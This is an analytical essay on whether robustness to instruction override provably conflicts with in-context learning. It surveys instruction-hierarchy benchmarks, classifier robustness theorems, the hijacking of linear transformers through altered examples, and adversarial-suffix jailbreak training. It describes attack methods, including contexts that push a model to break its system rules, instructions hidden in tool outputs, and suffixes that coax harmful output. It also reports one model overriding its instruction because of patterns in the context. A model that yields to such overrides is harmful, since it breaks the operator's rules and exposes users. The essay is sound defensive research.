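# Is there a provable tradeoff between resisting instruction override and general in-context learning?

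## What a proof of the tradeoff would have to show

A large language model reads text and produces a continuation. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it continues the text, and these normally stay fixed afterward. The model can still learn a task that it first meets in its input, an ability called in-context learning. For example, given three English words with their French equivalents and then a fourth English word alone, it will usually supply the French. The definition comes from Brown and colleagues (2020), and *Nested Learning* (2025) restates it as the ability to use knowledge from training to infer and perform a new task from context alone, whether that context contains a few examples or an instruction in ordinary language.

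An operator, the company that runs a chatbot or automated assistant, puts standing instructions at the start of the model's input, such as "discuss only our products," "keep customer records private" or "reply in French." These are called system instructions, and the operator intends them to take priority over the rest of the input. The rest is the context, which includes the user's messages, earlier turns of the conversation, documents and search results. An instruction override occurs when the context makes the model break its system instructions or a rule it learned in training.

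Suppose the system instructions read "answer only in French", and the user pastes in twenty questions with English answers, followed by a twenty-first question with no answer. The model can continue the pattern by replying in English, which breaks the rule, or follow the rule by replying in French, which leaves part of the pattern unlearned. This conflict can arise without malicious intent, since the user may just have had notes in English.

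Models that learn better in context may be easier to override, because the reply in English comes from the same ability that makes the model useful. That shared ability doesn't prove a tradeoff, and whether one can be proved depends largely on the exact claim.

### The French rule in real models

Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, ran something close to the French example on 13 models. They gave each model an instruction, such as to translate every question into Russian. They then added up to 50 prewritten answers, presented as the model's own, that did something else, such as translating into French. Finally, they asked one more question and checked whether the model followed the instruction or the pattern in the earlier answers. In the simplest versions, the instruction was to answer every question with a fixed string, such as "USA", while the prewritten answers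 all gave a different one, such as "EU". In those versions, the share of replies that followed the instruction, averaged over conversations of different lengths, ranged from 1% for Qwen3 235B to 99% for Llama 3.3 70B. The instruction was in the user's opening message, not the system instructions, so the experiment measures how a pattern competes with an instruction that doesn't have the higher rank of a system instruction.

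Camassa and Shiller print a record from Hermes-4 70B, a model that can write out its reasoning before it answers. After a long run of French translations, the reasoning went back and forth, then settled on the view that "the user might have intended French" and treated the Russian instruction as a mistake. The inference is defensible, because dozens of consistent examples are evidence about what somebody wants. The Bayesian view of in-context learning gives an exact way to weigh such evidence.

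Other overrides have little to do with learning. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) gave Gemma-4-31B-IT system instructions that included "Only respond in English", and ended the conversation with a user's request to rewrite the previous reply in French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time when one ordinary exchange came between the instructions and the request, and never when there were eight. These exchanges were benign chat, not demonstrations of rule-breaking, and mostly pushed the rule further back. The same model was almost always right when asked separately whether the request conflicted with a higher-ranking instruction. A theorem that ties override to learning would not explain this failure, and better retrieval of the rule might well fix it.

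Developers train models to rank instructions. The Chain of Command in OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* gives every instruction an authority level, which models should use to settle conflicts. According to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained models to follow lower-ranking requests that are compatible with higher-ranking ones and ignore those that conflict. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) did this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good replies, while a second model kept writing new conflicting messages. The training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 robustness tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score on hard science questions stayed at 83%, and its win rate against an older model in ordinary chat fell from 71% to 66%. Neither of these capability tests measures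 how well the model learns a new task from examples, so the small loss in capability is little evidence for or against the suspected tradeoff.

Ignoring the twenty pairs altogether would be the wrong fix, because developers also want models to use context. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a subsection, added to the Model Spec in October 2026, on how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people intend. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that this is because models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not cover.

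### The claim in symbols

Let A(M) stand for how well a model M learns tasks from context, and V(M) for how often context makes it break its system instructions. A tradeoff theorem would be a proof that

V(M) ≥ g(A(M)) for every model M in some class,

where g is a positive and increasing function.

The bound covers every model in the class, so a single member that learns well and never breaks its rules would refute it. Because g increases, the minimum override rate rises as learning improves. If g were constant, at 2% say, every model would sometimes be overridden, but a developer could make the model a better learner without raising that minimum. That would be an interesting impossibility result, but not a tradeoff. g also has to be positive over the range of A that useful models reach, or the bound doesn't constrain them. The inequality sets only a lower limit on overrides, so it allows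 models that learn badly and are also easy to override, and there are surely plenty of those.

A correlation across existing models would not prove a tradeoff, and Camassa and Shiller did not find one that suggests it. In their fixed-string versions, instruction-following had no significant correlation with two standard benchmarks. In the versions that called for full replies, the correlations were positive, at 0.35 with the hard science questions and 0.55 with a test of instruction-following, the latter just short of significance (p = 0.052). If anything, more capable models followed the instruction better. But 13 models is a small sample, and neither benchmark measures A.

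*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) uses a very general measure of in-context learning. It compares a model's loss, or prediction error, at the 500th token of a text with its loss at the 50th, where a token is a word or a piece of one. A larger drop means the model has made more use of the earlier text. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) uses a much stricter definition. A model learns a class of functions in context if, given enough examples of any function in the class, its expected error on a new input falls to some fixed level η, which may be zero. This definition allows proofs, but only about the chosen class of functions, and linear functions are very different from tasks like "answer like these twenty examples".

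Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, by contrast, define the term more broadly, to include any use of context that lowers later error. On their account, following an instruction is itself in-context learning. If obeying "answer only in French" draws on the same general ability as copying the twenty pairs, then a model that uses context better might be better at both, and it is no longer obvious whether improving A should raise or lower V.

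V needs an equally careful definition. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tests 32 model configurations on 2,323 scenarios in which a lower-ranking message conflicts with a higher-ranking requirement. Compliance with the higher-ranking requirement ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%, and one minus compliance is a reasonable V. But this V varies widely with the type of conflict and the model. When a tool's output carried an instruction to change the language of the reply, models resisted it only 45.9% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every one of the 1,824 conflicts that arrived through tools, in all five runs. V also depends on how much of the input conflicts with the system message. In *IHEval* (2025), performance on formatting rules fell from 79.6 to 68.9 and then to 59.5 as more parts of the input contradicted the system message.

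These are averages over a fixed list of contexts. A theorem might instead concern the worst case, where V counts as high if any context, however long or strange, can make the model break the rule. Claude Opus 4.6 could have an average V of zero and still have a high worst-case V. A model can also lower V by refusing. McCauley and colleagues count a refusal as a pass when the requirement is a prohibition, and they run separate scenarios with no conflict to check that models still do ordinary work. A proof needs to include A for much the same reason.

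### The version that is true by definition

The tradeoff needs no theorem if "learning from context" means learning whatever any context demonstrates, including breaking the rule. The twenty English pairs then set a task whose correct answer is in English, while the system instructions allow only French, so no reply can satisfy both. Any system, even a person or a lookup table, would have to fail the task or break the rule.

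The same point can pass for a real bound once it has some algebra around it. Say that a share p of all contexts demonstrate something forbidden, and let A be the share of all contexts whose task the model performs. Let A₀ be its success rate on the permitted tasks and F its success rate on the forbidden ones. Then

A = (1 − p)A₀ + pF.

Each success on a forbidden task is an override, so if V is the override rate on those contexts, V is at least F. And A₀ cannot exceed 1. Rearranging gives

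V ≥ 1 − (1 − A)/p.

With one context in ten forbidden and a learning score of 95%, the override rate on forbidden contexts is at least 50%. At a score of 100%, it is 100%. The right-hand side increases with A and is positive once A passes 1 − p, so over that range the bound has the form of a tradeoff theorem. But it holds only because A counts overrides as learning. If A₀ replaces A, the bound disappears, because A₀ = 1 and F = 0 satisfy the equation.

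So the open question concerns a model that learns every permitted task. Guo and colleagues define "permitted" formally. Their procedure starts with all possible replies and goes down the ranks from system to developer to user to tool. At each rank, it keeps only the replies that meet that rank's demands, or ignores those demands if no remaining reply meets them. A task set by the context is permitted if some reply can perform it and still satisfy the ranks above. But a real context can teach several things at once. The twenty pairs may show that answers should be short as well as in English. Since a short English answer is not a French one, applying the rule literally would discard the brevity along with the English. A sensible version would treat the two requirements separately, keeping the brevity and dropping the English.

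Perfect in-context learning on permitted tasks is logically compatible with complete resistance to instruction override. A procedure could achieve both by performing the demonstrated task whenever the system instructions permit it and otherwise following the instructions. This procedure is a well-defined function from inputs to replies, as long as the rules and examples are clear enough to have right answers and the input shows who wrote each part. A tradeoff theorem therefore cannot hold for the class of all functions on such inputs. Its proof has to identify something that prevents actual models from computing this function. That might be limited size, the way training selects the weights, or an input in which the marks of authorship are missing or easy to forge.

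It can also be unclear whether a rule has been broken at all. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to read one word as another, for instance "letter" as "mouse". Across 870 word pairs, the instruction raised the probability of the substitute word in a fill-in sentence from 0% to 59% on average. A single later sentence that used the words in the opposite way reversed the effect, though it never mentioned the instruction and had almost no effect on its own. This may be a small-scale override, or the model may have revised its interpretation of the instruction, as people do in the paper's example of hearing "Put the kettle on" and then a question about orange juice. A definition of V has to either count such cases or exclude them.

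### Four tests for a published result

Many theorems come near this claim, and four questions show how near.

A proof of the tradeoff would have to include a quantity for general in-context learning. Many proofs bound how easily an input can mislead a model but have no term for what the model can learn. Such a proof can give a lower bound on V, but it can't show that the bound rises with A. A term for one narrow kind of learning, such as fitting a line to labelled points, would help, but extending the result to learning tasks in general would need a further argument.

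A proof would have to distinguish instructions from other text. If it treats the whole input as one undivided string of evidence, the French rule and the English pairs count equally, and the proof omits the ranking that training is meant to instil. *ASIDE* (2025) measures whether a model makes this distinction, using a test with 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs. The test places a stray instruction either among the instructions or among the data, and a model scores well if it follows the stray instruction when it is among the instructions and ignores it when it is among the data. Whether text counts as an instruction can also depend on what the user has asked for. Kariyappa and Suh describe an email in which someone asks when a company's next model comes out. If the user wants a summary of the inbox, the email is data. If the user wants replies sent, the email becomes a request to act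 on, and may conflict with a system rule against sharing project details.

A proof of the tradeoff would have to show that it holds for every model in the class. Constructing one overridable model proves only that such a model exists. The spread between models in the experiments is a reason to insist on the stronger result. After fifty contrary answers, Llama 3.3 70B still gave the instructed string 95% of the time, while several other models had switched to the pattern within one or two.

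A proof of the tradeoff would have to rest on assumptions that fit deployed models. Proofs often assume a very simple network, a perfect statistical reasoner, unlimited prompt length or a model with no training in ranking instructions. Whether a model reasons in writing before it answers can also matter. When Camassa and Shiller switched on written reasoning in Hermes-4 70B, its rate of following the instruction in the fixed-string versions rose from 2% to 68%. A theorem about models that answer straight away might therefore apply to Hermes only when written reasoning is off.

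## The original theorem that robustness can cost accuracy

The best-known proof that resistance to attack can reduce performance concerns classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "dog" or "cat" to a picture. Changing a picture's pixels too slightly for a person to notice can make an accurate classifier confidently mislabel the picture. A classifier's standard accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs it labels correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after an adversary changes each input within a fixed limit, written ε.

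The usual defence is adversarial training, which searches for the most damaging permitted change to each training picture and trains the classifier on the result. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, measured its effect on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. An ordinary classifier had a standard accuracy of 92.2% and a robust accuracy of zero when the adversary could shift each pixel value by about 3% of its range. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy to 41.9% but lowered standard accuracy to 79.6%. They also proved that for some data no classifier can avoid a tradeoff between the two.

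### One strong feature and many weak ones

The proof uses invented data. Each input to the classifier is d + 1 numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first number, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d numbers comes from a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean ηy, where η is small.

Take p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only this average is therefore more accurate than one that uses only x₁, which matches the label 95% of the time.

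The adversary can now shift every number by up to ε = 2η, here 0.06. This is far too little to flip x₁ from +1 to −1, but it can move the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy, which gives the weak features exactly the distribution they have in the opposite class. The averaging classifier then gets about one input in a thousand right.

### Why no classifier escapes

Take any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ. Let e₁ be its error rate on ordinary inputs where x₁ matches the label, and e₂ its error rate on ordinary inputs where x₁ does not. Its overall error rate is then

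pe₁ + (1 − p)e₂ ≤ δ.

Under the attack, x₁ still matches the label with probability p, but the weak features point to the opposite class. To the classifier, such an input looks just like an ordinary input from the opposite class whose x₁ happens to be wrong. It makes mistakes on those at rate e₂, and the answer that would be a mistake there is the correct one here. So it is right at rate e₂. With probability 1 − p, x₁ is wrong as well, everything points to the opposite class, and the classifier is right only at rate e₁. Other attacks within the limit might do more damage, so

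robust accuracy ≤ pe₂ + (1 − p)e₁.

Because p is at least one half, 1 − p is no larger than p²/(1 − p). Substituting this gives

robust accuracy ≤ [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − p)e₂ + pe₁] ≤ δp/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 0.01/0.05, or 19%. On 5% of ordinary inputs x₁ is wrong, and a classifier with only 1% error overall must predict the opposite of x₁ on at least four fifths of them. The attack makes the other 95% of inputs look like these, so the classifier can be right on at most a fifth of that 95%. At a standard accuracy of 96%, the bound rises to 76%. A classifier that reads only x₁ has 95% standard accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

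If A is standard accuracy and V is the failure rate under attack, the result becomes

V ≥ 1 − p(1 − A)/(1 − p).

For p = 0.95, the right-hand side is positive once A passes about 94.7%, and it increases with A. This is a true tradeoff for this data, and A does not count successful attacks as successes. More training data or a better classifier would not help, because the proof concerns the distribution itself and does not use the classifier's form. Only a companion theorem is about a linear classifier, although *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) describes the main result that way. The companion theorem shows that ordinary training gives a particular linear classifier over 99% standard accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy on this data, while adversarial training gives it accuracy p on both measures.

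### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's error under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without an adversary. Boundary error is the share of inputs that it gets right but that are within ε of its decision boundary, where its answer changes, so a permitted perturbation can move them across. The equation holds for every classifier by definition, and it allows both errors to be zero. There is a tradeoff only if some property of the data makes one error grow as the other shrinks.

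Their example of such data is a line from 0 to 1, divided into segments of length ε with alternating labels. A classifier that matches these labels has no natural error, but an adversary can move any input into a neighboring segment, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an adversary.

Zhang and colleagues based a training method called TRADES on the split. It penalises wrong answers on unaltered inputs, also penalises answers that change when an input is altered by up to distance ε, and lets the developer set the balance between the two penalties. Its robust accuracy reached about 57%, in a setting where the best defence in an earlier survey reached about 47%.

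When the adversary pushes an input from one strip into the next, the correct label changes, and the accurate classifier is marked wrong for giving the new label. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) calls the resulting tradeoff an "illusion". If changes that alter the true label don't count as adversarial, the most accurate classifier also does best against the adversary, and the tradeoff disappears.

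The data of Tsipras and colleagues is open to the same complaint. With the numbers above, a typical altered input is over three million times more likely to come from the opposite class than from its own, even when x₁ still matches its own class. Even a perfect statistician would choose the opposite class, and the theorem counts this as a failure because it keeps the original label. Keeping the label is easy to defend for photographs, since a person who looks at an altered picture of a dog still sees a dog, but there is no similar way to check the label of invented numbers.

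### Real images

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested whether real pictures from different classes are as close together as the theorem requires. They measured the distance between two pictures as the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, the closest training pictures from different classes are 0.212 apart, nearly seven times the 0.031 by which experimenters usually let the adversary change each pixel value. They found that three other image collections were also well separated once they set aside a handful of duplicate or very noisy pictures.

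When classes are separated this way, a classifier can be both accurate and robust. If every two classes are at least 2r apart, the classifier can label each input by its nearest class. An adversary who moves an input by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from any other, so the label stays correct. This argument doesn't apply to the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, because its classes overlap and its ε spans the whole gap between the class means.

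That is a good reply to the claim that the tradeoff is inherent in image classification, but it proves only that a suitable classifier exists. The nearest-class rule requires knowing where every possible dog picture lies, and the measurements cover only the pictures in the collections. The robust networks that Yang and colleagues trained still lost standard accuracy. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network scored 93.8% on standard accuracy and zero on robust accuracy, while the most robust version of TRADES scored 84.5% and 48.6%. Its standard accuracy on the training pictures was nearly 99%, so much of the problem was generalising to new ones. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, raised robust accuracy to 52.3% and barely changed standard accuracy.

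Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, explain how a shortage of data can create this tradeoff even when a perfect classifier exists. They allow only changes that preserve the right answer, so the complaint about labels doesn't apply. Suppose the correct output equals the first coordinate, and the learner has no data yet about the first two coordinates. It uses the smallest weights that fit its data, so it gives both a weight of zero. If we add one correct example, the input (1, 1, 0) with output 1, the learner fits it by giving each of the two coordinates a weight of ½. Its error on the first coordinate's weight falls from 1 to ½, but its error on the second's rises from 0 to ½. The correct example therefore increases the learner's overall error if inputs vary enough along the second coordinate (in this case,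 with more than three times the variance of the first).

More data should fix this, and on CIFAR-10 adversarial training did reduce accuracy less as the labelled training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues had reported roughly the opposite. They found that adversarial training improved accuracy when data was scarce and reduced it when data was plentiful, most clearly on handwritten digits. So the trend probably depends on the dataset and the strength of the attack.

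Raghunathan and colleagues also tested a remedy called robust self-training, in which an ordinary classifier labels many unlabelled pictures and a second classifier then trains robustly on all the pictures. They proved that, in their linear setting with unlimited unlabelled data, this never increases standard error and lowers robust error to the level of standard error. On CIFAR-10, with 500,000 extra pictures, robust self-training raised one method's standard accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8% and its robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%. An ordinary classifier that used the same extra pictures reached a standard accuracy of 96.4%, still 4.6 points higher.

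*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, still presents the theorem as a claim about some distributions, opening with the words "There are distributions where". Morris and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on how far robust training moves the best boundary. If the classifier can take any shape and the two classes give way to each other cleanly at the boundary, the shift is at most a constant times ε, or times √ε where the boundary has corners, so it vanishes as the adversary weakens. This doesn't contradict the older theorem, in which x₁ jumps between two values and so falls outside their smoothness conditions. Their result also measures how far the boundary moves, which is different from how many errors result.

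*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust image classifiers, published between 2018 and 2024, with ordinary ones. Robust models that could be matched to an ordinary model of the same or similar design had standard accuracy 3.5 to 17.5 points lower on average, depending on the test. Only two were more accurate than their match, each by about 0.4 points. For images, the loss of accuracy is large and persistent in practice, but the evidence that it is unavoidable is weak.

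### From pictures to prompts

The theorem suggests a possible analogy to instruction override, in which x₁ stands for the system instructions, the weak features for the many hints in the context, and y for the reply the operator would want. Under this analogy, the French rule is the strong feature, and the twenty English pairs are the weak features that together outweigh it.

The algebra carries over fairly well in this translation. The proof requires an adversary who can make the weak features look as they would if the other answer were right, but it doesn't require the change to be small, so twenty pasted pairs would do as well as a faint shift in 10,000 numbers. The purpose of the size limit was to justify keeping the original label.

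Attackers of language models have no such limit and can write whatever they like, whether to coax a model into harmful output or to hide instructions in documents that it reads. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that image researchers restrict the adversary because replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog is not an interesting attack. Rando and colleagues add that for harmful output, researchers see no need to keep the input similar, because the output would be wrong whatever the input was.

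Some system instructions work the same way. If the rule is "keep customer records private", no context makes disclosure right, so the instruction always identifies the right answer and p = 1. In the theorem's setting, saying that system instructions outrank the context means setting p = 1 for whatever they cover. As p approaches 1, p/(1 − p) grows without limit and the bound no longer constrains anything. At p = 1, a model that decides by reading x₁ alone is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

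The theorem constrains a model only where instructions fail to convey what the operator wants. Suppose that happens in 5% of conversations, perhaps because the operator wrote "answer only in French" and forgot the customers who are learning English, and that honest context reveals the problem. A model that gives the wanted reply 99% of the time must then follow the context in at least four fifths of those conversations. An attacker who can imitate such context would succeed at least 81% of the time. Better instructions would reduce this serious weakness. If they were right 99% of the time, the same calculation would allow a robust accuracy of up to 99%. An authorship mark that the attacker can't forge would also break the argument, because faked context would no longer look like honest context.

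In many conversations the context should change the reply. If the twenty pairs show that the user wants short answers, the best reply changes from a long French sentence to a short one, and a model trained to keep its reply the same would still give the long one. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found the same fault in image classifiers. They made small changes to pictures that led human labellers to assign a different class, while classifiers with proven robustness to changes of that size kept the old answer. Training the classifiers to ignore changes that don't affect the class had made them more likely to ignore changes that do. This is closer to the suspected conflict between resisting context and learning from it, though a classifier that tracked the true label would make neither error.

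The theorem clearly passes the coverage test, one of the four tests for a published result, because it applies to every classifier on its data. It fails the test about general in-context learning because it doesn't measure it. A is accuracy on a single task fixed in advance, and the weak features are clues to one label, not demonstrations of a new task. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a similar tradeoff for simple models that do learn in context. The theorem also fails the test about instructions. Nothing requires the classifier to follow the strong feature, which is useful only because of how often it matches the label, and the weak features together can outweigh it.

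The theorem's assumptions are a mixed fit for deployed models. Unlike most theorems in this area, it assumes nothing about a model's size, design or training. But the bound depends on the data, above all on p. To apply it to a real assistant, one would have to measure how often the assistant's system instructions point to the wrong reply, and how well an attacker can fake the context that would correct them.

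## Robustness theorems for models that learn in context

Unlike the classifier theorem, a newer group of theorems measures in-context learning, because it covers models that work out their task from examples in the input. The models are very small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer's attention layers let each position in the input draw on the other positions, with weights that depend on what those positions contain. Standard attention passes the weights through a softmax function, which makes the mathematics hard, so these theorems use linear attention, which omits the softmax.

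The input is a list of n examples followed by a query. Each example pairs a vector x of d numbers with a label y, and the query is a vector x_q without a label. In the regression version, a hidden vector w sets every label through y = w·x, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. Each task has a new w, so the model can't memorise the answer during training and has to infer it from the examples. If the entries of every x come from a standard normal distribution, training leads a single layer of linear attention to the prediction

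ŷ = s × (1/n) × Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x_q),

where s is a number between 0 and 1. Each example contributes its label, weighted by how closely its x lines up with the query. Over many examples the average of yᵢxᵢ approaches w, so the prediction is on average s times the correct answer. One step of gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, would give the same formula if it started from w = 0.

### One altered example

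*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) studies "hijacking", in which an attacker replaces some of the examples to make the model output a number the attacker chose. The paper proves that replacing a single example is enough to hijack a one-layer linear transformer at any point in its training.

Under this formula, adding Δ to one label moves the prediction by sΔ(xᵢ·x_q)/n. An attacker can therefore produce any output by choosing Δ, unless xᵢ·x_q is exactly zero, which has probability zero for normally distributed inputs. A longer context increases n and shrinks the effect, but the attacker can compensate with a larger Δ. A second version of the attack alters only x and works with any nonzero label.

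The same formula implies a small tradeoff theorem, though Anwar and colleagues don't state it. Suppose the size of labels is limited, so that Δ is bounded. Let A = s be the share of the correct answer that the model recovers from clean examples, and let V be the distance the attacker can move the prediction. Then V = A × Δ|xᵢ·x_q|/n. Among models of this form, a better learner is always easier to hijack, and the only safe model has s = 0, which means it learns nothing from the examples.

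### The mean, the shrunken mean and the median

A simpler task shows where this conflict comes from. A model reads twenty values that should all be 1 and has to estimate the underlying number. If an attacker changes one value to 100, the mean rises from 1 to 119/20, or 5.95.

Ridge shrinkage, a common way to make an estimate more cautious, adds a penalty λ on large estimates. Here it divides the sum of the values by 20 + λ instead of 20. With λ = 20, the estimate on the altered data is 119/40, or 2.98, which is much better than 5.95. But the estimate on clean data is 20/40, or 0.5, so the penalty halves what is learned from clean data as well as the error caused by the altered value. No other choice of λ does better, because the altered value moves the estimate by 99/(20 + λ), which is always 4.95 times the clean estimate of 20/(20 + λ).

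The median, the middle value when all twenty stand in order, is 1 with or without the attack.

| Values changed to 100 | Mean | Ridge, λ = 20 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 5.95 | 2.98 | 1 |
| 9 | 45.55 | 22.78 | 1 |
| 11 | 55.45 | 27.73 | 100 |

So the conflict applies to linear estimators, in which every value affects the estimate in proportion to its size. The median recovers the clean value exactly despite up to nine bad ones, which makes it a counterexample to any theorem that extends the conflict to all estimators. When the clean values have normally distributed noise, the median needs about 57% more of them than the mean does to reach the same precision. That percentage doesn't depend on how extreme the attacker's values are.

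The median fails once the attacker controls half of the values, and so does any other method that uses only the values. If ten values are 1 and ten are 100, the true value could be 1, with the attacker having changed ten values to 100, or it could be 100, with ten changed to 1. No such method can be right in both cases.

This limit matters a lot for language models. If an assistant reads forty search results and an attacker planted one of them, the honest majority can in principle outweigh it. But in the French example, the user wrote all twenty pairs, so there is no honest majority.

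Finding an equivalent of the median for regression is harder than finding the median of a list of numbers. Anwar and colleagues note that ordinary least squares, the textbook method of fitting a line, is also linear in the labels and has the same weakness. Statisticians have made significant progress on efficient robust alternatives only in the last decade or so.

### Robustness by learning less

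A one-layer linear transformer can't compute a median, so adversarial training can only make it more cautious. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much more cautious it becomes. The attacker controls M extra examples at the end of the list and can move the x of each by up to ε, but can't change the labels. These examples represent an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that an attacker appends to a harmful request to make a language model comply.

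For standard normal inputs, their theorem on the trained weights reduces to

1/s = 1 + (1 + d)/(n + M) + ε²dM²/(n + M)².

The last term is the effect of adversarial training. For d = 20, with 40 clean examples and 20 that the attacker can alter, ordinary training (ε = 0) gives s = 0.74. Adversarial training against an attacker who can move each x by √20, about the length of a typical x, reduces s to 0.022. The resulting model is hard to hijack because its examples barely affect its output, and it recovers about 2% of the correct answer on clean data. Fu and colleagues analyse training on an upper bound of the attacker's damage because the bound is easier to handle, so training on the exact damage might reduce s less.

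Their main result is about length. They bound the trained model's error under attack by a sum of three terms, of order

d, d²/n and n²M_test²/M_train⁴,

where M_train and M_test are the numbers of altered examples in training and in the attack. The third term stays the same size as long as M_train grows like the square root of M_test. To resist an attack a hundred times longer, training would need attacks only about ten times longer.

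The bound is too weak to show that a robust model still learns. For standard normal inputs, its first term is at least 2d. A model that always answers zero has an average error of d/2 on the paper's scale, whatever the attacker does. The bound therefore allows at least four times the error of a model that ignores its input.

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, make the link between caution and robustness explicit. Their adversary leaves the examples honest and changes which tasks the model meets, by shifting the distribution of w by up to a distance ρ. (The measure is the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least average movement that turns one distribution into the other.) They bound the worst-case error by

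ordinary error + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√n + smaller terms,

where m is the width of an attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer. It follows that the shift a model can tolerate grows with √m, and that the number of extra examples it needs grows with ρ².

One of their corollaries comes close to the suspected tradeoff. In their model, λ is the variance of the label noise divided by the variance of w across training tasks. When λ is large, examples are noisy and tasks resemble one another, so a well-trained model relies more on its prior, which it learned before seeing the examples. According to the corollary, a larger λ lowers both C₁ and C₂. A model that relies more on its prior would then be less sensitive to a shift in tasks, but its peak performance would be slightly lower.

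The argument for this corollary is unsound. The theorem sets C₂ to ½ whatever λ is. More seriously, the proof accounts for how the task changes the model's prediction but not for how it changes the correct answer. Suppose the twenty values are all 10 instead of 1, and none are corrupted. The mean correctly predicts 10, but ridge with λ = 20 predicts 5, so its error grows from 0.5 to 5. Relying on the prior protects a model against corrupted examples but makes it worse at unusual tasks with uncorrupted examples, which are the shift the paper defines.

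The proof also assumes that a single layer performs ridge regression exactly. Ridge regression requires inverting a matrix built from the examples, but the single-layer formula above contains only a sum over them. Zhang, Zhang and Liu checked their main derivations in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step, but this doesn't show that the starting assumptions are true.

### What larger networks do

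Standard transformers, with softmax and several layers, can compute much more than a weighted sum. Anwar and colleagues trained eight-layer GPT-2-style networks on the same regression task, with 20-dimensional inputs and 40 examples, and found that they were also vulnerable after ordinary training. An attacker who searched for the most damaging change could usually hijack them by altering one x, but an attacker who could alter only labels generally had to alter several.

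Adversarial training then worked surprisingly well. Networks trained against three altered examples resisted attacks on seven much better than ordinary networks did. Adding the attacks only in a final stage, one fifth as long as the original training, was enough. Accuracy on clean examples fell moderately when the networks trained against altered labels, and very slightly when they trained against altered x's. Clean accuracy would have collapsed if the robustness had come from shrinkage, as it did in the one-layer model.

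These networks seem to use some other method of estimation. Attacks that Anwar and colleagues calculated for the one-layer formula increased the larger networks' errors but didn't produce the number the attacker wanted. Nobody has worked out what the adversarially trained networks compute, but their robustness appears to depend on the share of corrupted examples, as the median's does. Longer contexts could make the networks more robust when the number of altered examples was fixed, but robustness was about the same at every length when the proportion was fixed.

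*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2026) applies a similar idea to choosing actions. It trains a model to find the best action while a set of attackers, trained alongside it, falsify the rewards in its context. Here too, the corruption is in the data the model learns from.

Fu and colleagues tested their square-root rule on five language models with seven or eight billion parameters. They trained each model to refuse harmful requests that ended in an adversarial suffix. Training with 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate of attacks with up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment. When the test used the same attack method as the training, the success rate correlated strongly with √M_test/M_train in all five models. For other attack methods the correlation was weaker, and for some models it was absent, in several cases because training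 had already reduced the success rate to nearly zero.

Lengthening the training suffixes didn't help against an attack that rewrites the request in ordinary language. The attack's success rate on Vicuna-7B was 84% before training, 42% after training with 20-token suffixes and 55% after training with 50-token suffixes. All the models also became somewhat less useful in ordinary chat, although graders still preferred their replies to those of an older reference model about half the time or more. As in the GPT-5-Mini experiment, chat quality is weak evidence about A.

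Zhang, Zhang and Liu measured something closer to A. They gave 21 language models a few labelled examples of a classification task and flipped some of the labels. For each model, they recorded the largest share of flipped labels at which accuracy stayed above 70%. This share correlated at 0.90 with accuracy on clean examples, so the better learners also tended to be more robust, the opposite of a simple tradeoff.

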